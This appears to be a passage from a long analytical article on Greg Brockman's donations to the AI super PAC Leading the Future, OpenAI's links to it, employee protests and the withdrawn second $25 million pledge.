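Build American AI endorsed SB 315 on 28 May, shortly after OpenAI did. The legislature had already passed the bill, so the endorsement came too late to win any votes, though it may have had some value because the governor had not yet signed. The group also criticised the bill's outside audits, the main thing that made it stricter than the laws in other states. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, it said that audits would be important "if implemented properly and professionally" but could become politicised or ineffective if bureaucrats without enough expertise ran them.

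LTF also endorsed the RAISE Act around this time, after Governor Hochul secured changes that weakened it. New York's legislature had originally passed an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, but that requirement was dropped during months of negotiations that the NYU center said involved "heavy industry influence".

LTF's new position closely matched OpenAI's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was promoting what he called "reverse federalism", in which the laws of California, New York and Illinois would become the model for a national one. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's change influenced LTF's, but doesn't prove it. LTF also had its own reasons to soften its position, because preemption had failed repeatedly in Congress and voters were turning against AI. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had given LTF twice as much as the Brockmans, was pushing in the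 opposite direction. Another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

### State rules or strict rules?

LTF's directors say they want AI regulation, as long as it is national. In May 2026 LTF endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said that AI needs regulating, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A group that opposed every rule would probably not have endorsed them. But the Democrats' reasons for wanting regulation included privacy, security, jobs and the environment, and politicians who want rules on those subjects may have no firm view on catastrophic risks.

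LTF's co-director Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the group did not oppose state laws either, and cited its support for the RAISE Act. But LTF was still attacking Bores in June, after it had accepted the act, which was the state law he was best known for. That makes it hard to explain the campaign against him as a defence of national rules.

The two networks also disagree less about preemption than their advertising suggests. Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a "comprehensive federal approach". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI in the House, said that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". The important disagreement is therefore over how much a national law would require of developers, and LTF has committed to very little on that. "Strong and smart" could describe a law that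 requires outside audits or one that requires only a published safety plan.

LTF's record gives a better idea of what it would accept. It opposed the author of the stricter RAISE Act, then endorsed the weaker version. Its non-profit endorsed SB 315 but objected to how the audits might work. Rozen also reports that LTF opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Some safety rules are meant to cause delay. The RAISE Act included one, a ban on releasing dangerous models, until Hochul removed it. LTF could support such a ban only if it thought the delay was justified, and it has not named a case where it would think so.

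This evidence suggests that LTF tolerates moderate safety rules, especially after they have passed, and resists rules that could stop a company from releasing a model. Critics have good evidence that LTF works against stricter rules, but they are wrong if they mean that it opposes all regulation. Whether opposing the stricter rules also works against OpenAI's mission depends on whether those rules would do more good than harm, and supporters of the mission can reasonably disagree about that.

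LTF's candidates have taken positions closer to its early campaign for preemption than to its later endorsements of AI laws. Andy Barr, whom it backed for the Senate in Kentucky, told a newspaper in March that he supported federal legislation to stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules. Julia Letlow, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, and Amanda McKinney, a House candidate in Washington state, both say on their websites that they oppose "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. All three could still vote for a moderate federal safety law, but their positions don't commit them to one, and the legislation Barr supports could undo the state laws that LTF now says it supports.

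### The gift to MAGA Inc.

Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Donald Trump, each paying half as they had with LTF. According to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of the year, so the couple supplied about a quarter of it.

Critics link the two gifts because Trump and LTF wanted similar AI policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* pointed out that OpenAI and the rest of the industry stood to benefit from the administration's plans for lighter regulation, set federally rather than by the states. On this reading, the gift to LTF would help elect a friendly Congress, and the gift to MAGA Inc. would win goodwill in the White House.

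Trump's later decisions make the link more relevant to safety. In early June 2026 he signed an executive order under which AI companies can choose to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in a draft. Sacks had reportedly warned Trump that federal reviews could slow innovation and help China. The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration, which the Brockmans had helped politically, was keeping federal safety checks voluntary while strongly opposing state ones.

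No public evidence shows that the Brockmans asked for any of this. MAGA Inc. supports Trump on every issue, and a donor may want access to a president without expecting a particular decision. The gift to MAGA Inc. is therefore weaker evidence about Brockman's views on AI safety than his gift to LTF, which exists to influence AI policy.

It did cause more trouble with customers. Attack of the Fanboy reported that a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because of Brockman's support for Trump. By June 2026 the organisers said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That would be less than 0.1% of the billion or so people who use ChatGPT, though a larger share of those who pay for it. The number comes from the campaign, and some of those who pledged may not have cancelled. Since the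 boycott was mainly about Trump, the number is also weak evidence of how many customers objected to LTF.

### Brockman's call for safeguards in October 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, Brockman was one of six technology executives who signed a voluntary safety agreement with Trump. They promised to work with "independent auditors" and ensure that their AI systems would not hack other systems in unintended ways. On 21 October 2026, Rozen reported for Reuters that LTF was meanwhile spending millions of dollars across at least 48 congressional races, including on candidates who opposed restrictions on AI.

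Charlie Blaettler of the super PAC Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of offering "lip service to regulation" because they could see where public opinion was. That may be unfair to Brockman, who may have changed his mind. He had given his $25 million 13 months earlier, OpenAI had since changed its position on several laws, and the *New York Times* had reported that the couple would not pay the rest of their pledge. But LTF could still use the money he had given it, and his spokesperson declined to discuss the donations with Reuters. The agreement he signed was voluntary, and only Congress could make its promises binding across the country.

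## The staff protest, OpenAI's statement and the unpaid $25 million

Greg Brockman said the $25 million that he and his wife gave Leading the Future was their own money, spent in a personal capacity. In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI employees raised concerns with the company's global affairs team about its links to the super PAC and some of OpenAI's own policy positions. In May, they questioned the head of that team, Chris Lehane, at a meeting that one employee described to Transformer as tense. They wanted the company to explain its relationship with the super PAC.

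On 28 May Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding LTF. Four days later the company made the same point at greater length in a blog post. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article that draws on internal Slack messages. The preview suggests the company wrote the post partly for its own staff.

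OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that it would be open about it if that changed. It said that it did not direct Leading the Future's activities "or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. It added that employees were free to give money or advice to political organisations, but spoke only for themselves when they did.

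The post pleased some of the critics. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said that he was happy with it and that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about LTF. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that staff could now show it to congressional aides, presumably because some aides had mistaken LTF's positions for OpenAI's.

### Funding, advice and control

OpenAI could be responsible for LTF if it paid for the network, helped to design it, or told the directors what to do. The quality of the evidence for these three claims varies greatly.

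Lehane was among the people who advised on the creation of LTF, its two partisan super PACs and its non-profit, Build American AI. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" and said he had no current involvement. Lehane told *Wired* he had also advised Brockman on his political spending, though only "in a very general way".

OpenAI left all of this out of its statement. The line about employees who advise political organisations in their own time may have referred to Lehane, but political strategy is his job at OpenAI, so it is hard to separate his work for the company from his private advice. A spokesperson had also said OpenAI had "not provided funding or any support" to LTF or Build American AI. That is accurate only if Lehane's help doesn't count as support from the company.

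Lehane may have done more than give general advice. People who work on AI policy believe he picked Josh Vlasto as one of LTF's two directors. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when Transformer asked, though that doesn't confirm it. The claim is plausible because the two men had worked together on Fairshake, according to the Tech Oversight Project. If it is true, Lehane helped decide who would run the network, but that wouldn't show he gave Vlasto instructions afterwards.

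The case that OpenAI paid for LTF rests on text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On 3 May he told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how he, Lehane and LTF's directors divided the work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-director, Zac Moffatt. He wrote that those two ran LTF, which funded his group.

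LTF and OpenAI both contradicted him. LTF's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said that no part of the network, including its non-profits, had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer's loosely worded text is weak evidence that OpenAI itself paid, given two specific denials on the record. He was well placed to know who funded his work and had no obvious reason to invent a link to OpenAI, but he may have used the company's name to mean its president, as reporters often did. His second message fits that reading. If LTF paid for Build American AI, LTF's donors were in a loose sense his funders too, and the Brockmans were among the largest. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

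The denial about the Brockmans is accurate only for direct gifts, because the lead committee paid Build American AI $500,000 from an account that had received about half its money from the couple.

There is least evidence that OpenAI controlled LTF. Having "a say" is influence rather than control, and by Leamer's own account the funders exercised it through Moffatt and Vlasto. LTF did become more favorable to state AI laws soon after OpenAI did, but it had its own reasons to change. Meanwhile, Lehane was publicly complaining about the group, telling the news service WP Intelligence that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics". If OpenAI had controlled LTF, it could have stopped the tactics that were embarrassing it, although a company that wanted to hide its influence would also be expected to complain in public.

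The Tech Oversight Project rejected these distinctions. It accused OpenAI of lying and called LTF Lehane's "brainchild", and its director, Sacha Haworth, said the company and the super PAC were "two sides of the same coin". These claims go beyond the public evidence. The *Wall Street Journal*, as Gizmodo noted, reported that Lehane took part in early conversations about founding LTF, which makes him an adviser, perhaps an important one, but not necessarily its inventor. Haworth also said that OpenAI opposed the strongest safety laws, although it had already endorsed the one in Illinois. She had better grounds for suspicion about the network's origins, because OpenAI had been closer to LTF than readers of its statement would have guessed.

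### The influencers and the anonymous accounts

OpenAI also wrote in its statement that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use astroturfing (paid advocacy made to look like spontaneous public opinion). The passage doesn't name LTF, but Jain took it as criticism of the group's tactics.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz had already uncovered a campaign linked to LTF that paid social media influencers to spread anti-China messages. The agency that ran the campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto.

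Days after OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Lorenz and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had exposed them as sock puppets, accounts whose operators pose as independent members of the public. The accounts were a clear example of what OpenAI had just condemned. Lehane had helped to plan Build American AI, and LTF funded it partly with Brockman's money.

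If the agency's account is right, one of LTF's directors personally supervised the influencer campaign. Build American AI blamed its vendor for the X accounts, and no public evidence shows whether anyone at LTF ordered or knew about them. Nothing ties OpenAI to the campaign or the accounts.

Still, the episodes made OpenAI's defence more awkward. The company had said that it could not see into LTF's operations. If so, it could not check whether a group that the public associated with OpenAI was meeting the company's standards. Brockman was in a better position to object because he was one of LTF's most important donors.

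### Brockman's message to staff

On 11 June, ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack: "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company". He said he regretted that it had become such a distraction, and that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The *New York Times* later obtained the message, and Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, and Yildirim quote from it.

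The message bears directly on whether the gift was Brockman's alone. OpenAI held that his donations were separate from the company's views. Brockman agreed that the money was separate, but he accepted that LTF was damaging OpenAI's reputation anyway, and the critics on his staff had been right in that sense.

He apologised for the trouble LTF had caused his colleagues but did not criticise its aims or its campaign against Alex Bores, which was then in its last two weeks. The phrase "at this time" left him free to give again.

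He also wrote that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He may have meant the mood inside OpenAI. If he meant LTF, he evidently thought a large donor could change its direction, which would fit Leamer's remark about funders having a say. LTF had begun to endorse state safety laws only a couple of weeks earlier, but no public evidence connects that change to Brockman.

### Employees' own donations

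By then, some employees were opposing LTF with their own money. In mid-July *Wired* reported that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC founded partly to counter Brockman's side. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, contributed $200,000. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, the researcher who had welcomed OpenAI's statement, gave $5,000 each.

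Cerón Uribe therefore supplied about 93% of the money, so the total reflects his commitment more than the size of the protest. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.48 million supporting Bores, and $28,000 to three candidates: Bores, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law. He told *Wired* that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules holding private companies accountable. He called the donation to Guardrails Alliance an "easy" decision because the group was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires.

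The gifts to candidates are better evidence of wider discontent. Donors who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to the same three campaigns. Federal law caps what one person can give a candidate, so one or two wealthy employees could not have given it all. But these donors were a small part of a workforce of thousands, and their gifts don't show what the rest thought.

Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June and hoped to reach $15 million, while LTF's lead committee had taken in nearly $76 million. The donations to Guardrails Alliance were significant more for the donors' jobs than for their size. Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode, said that the people with the clearest view of the technology's risks were worried that "we aren't on track to get this right". She also gave OpenAI some credit because its employees apparently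 felt able to oppose their leaders in public.

Bruce Freed runs the Center for Political Accountability, a group that wants companies to disclose and oversee more of their political spending. He thought the larger problem lay with the executives, whose personal contributions he said "can pose a serious risk to a company". He said boards should consider the effect on the company's reputation when an executive's politics overlap with its business or regulatory interests.

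Brockman's gift fits that description far better than those of his colleagues. The largest contribution Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in 2025 was $7,000 to a committee supporting Senator Mark Warner. Few people would read a company's policy into a gift of that size, but it is much easier to do so when an AI company's president gives $25 million to a group that exists to influence AI law.

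### Why the second payment never came

The *New York Times* revealed on 30 September that the Brockmans did not intend to pay the second half of their $50 million pledge. Brockman had not announced the decision outside the company, and neither the couple nor LTF would comment. Guardrails Alliance attributed the decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The headline of Lovely's article likewise states that employees "forced" Brockman to back down.

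Employees' confrontation with Lehane in May can't explain why the Brockmans' second $25 million was late in the first place. LTF had told the *Times* in February that the money would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz paid their own second instalment that month, but the Brockmans still hadn't paid by the end of March. Staff may have complained to Brockman privately before the May meeting, or he may have had doubts of his own or just been slow to pay.

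Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. This is some evidence that he had doubts, and he may well have meant what he said. But by then he was answering critics inside and outside the company, so the remark doesn't show what he thought in March. A donor can also disagree with some of a group's spending and keep funding it.

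The evidence for staff pressure is stronger for June. Brockman told employees the news first, soon after they had protested, and the regret he expressed was about the effect on them. Most likely, he was hesitating, or at least in no hurry, before the protest became visible, and the protest then made it much harder for him to pay. Later events could only have reinforced the decision. News of the gifts to Guardrails Alliance came about five weeks after his message, and in September roughly 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging their party's leaders to refuse LTF's money.

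If the employees' protest was the deciding factor, they achieved far more by embarrassing Brockman than by donating. He withheld $25 million, more than 100 times what the seven had given to Guardrails Alliance. Withholding it probably affected the elections less than the amount suggests, since LTF, as Stan noted, was not short of money.

### Altman's view of the money

Altman criticised the industry's election spending in a Politico interview published on 5 October. He conceded that it was clearly not working, according to InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of Politico's article. He argued that putting money into politics would not make people like AI more, and that many in the industry showed no understanding of what worried the public. The conservative site Townhall reported his remarks under a blunter headline, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped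 Massively* (Charles, 2026).

The interviewer also asked about Brockman's $25 million and his Slack message. In the condensed Chinese version, Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman replied that he had not read the message closely. He said that he himself had stopped giving to candidates because AI was at the centre of political controversy and OpenAI was working more and more with the public sector. He also said he neither knew how to stop the political arms race nor had the power to. That was true of the industry as a whole, but he avoided the question of what OpenAI should expect of its own president.

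Altman complained that the spending had failed to win the public over. He did not say that LTF had been wrong to want lighter rules, and in some respects he wanted them himself. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026) quotes him as saying in the same interview that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, though he excluded the gravest risks, such as a serious loss of control.

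By late September, Yildirim reported, OpenAI was backing the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that planned to work with local politicians on standards for data centres and to prevent moratoriums on building them. LTF had been fighting the same moratoriums, but this time OpenAI itself was among the backers.
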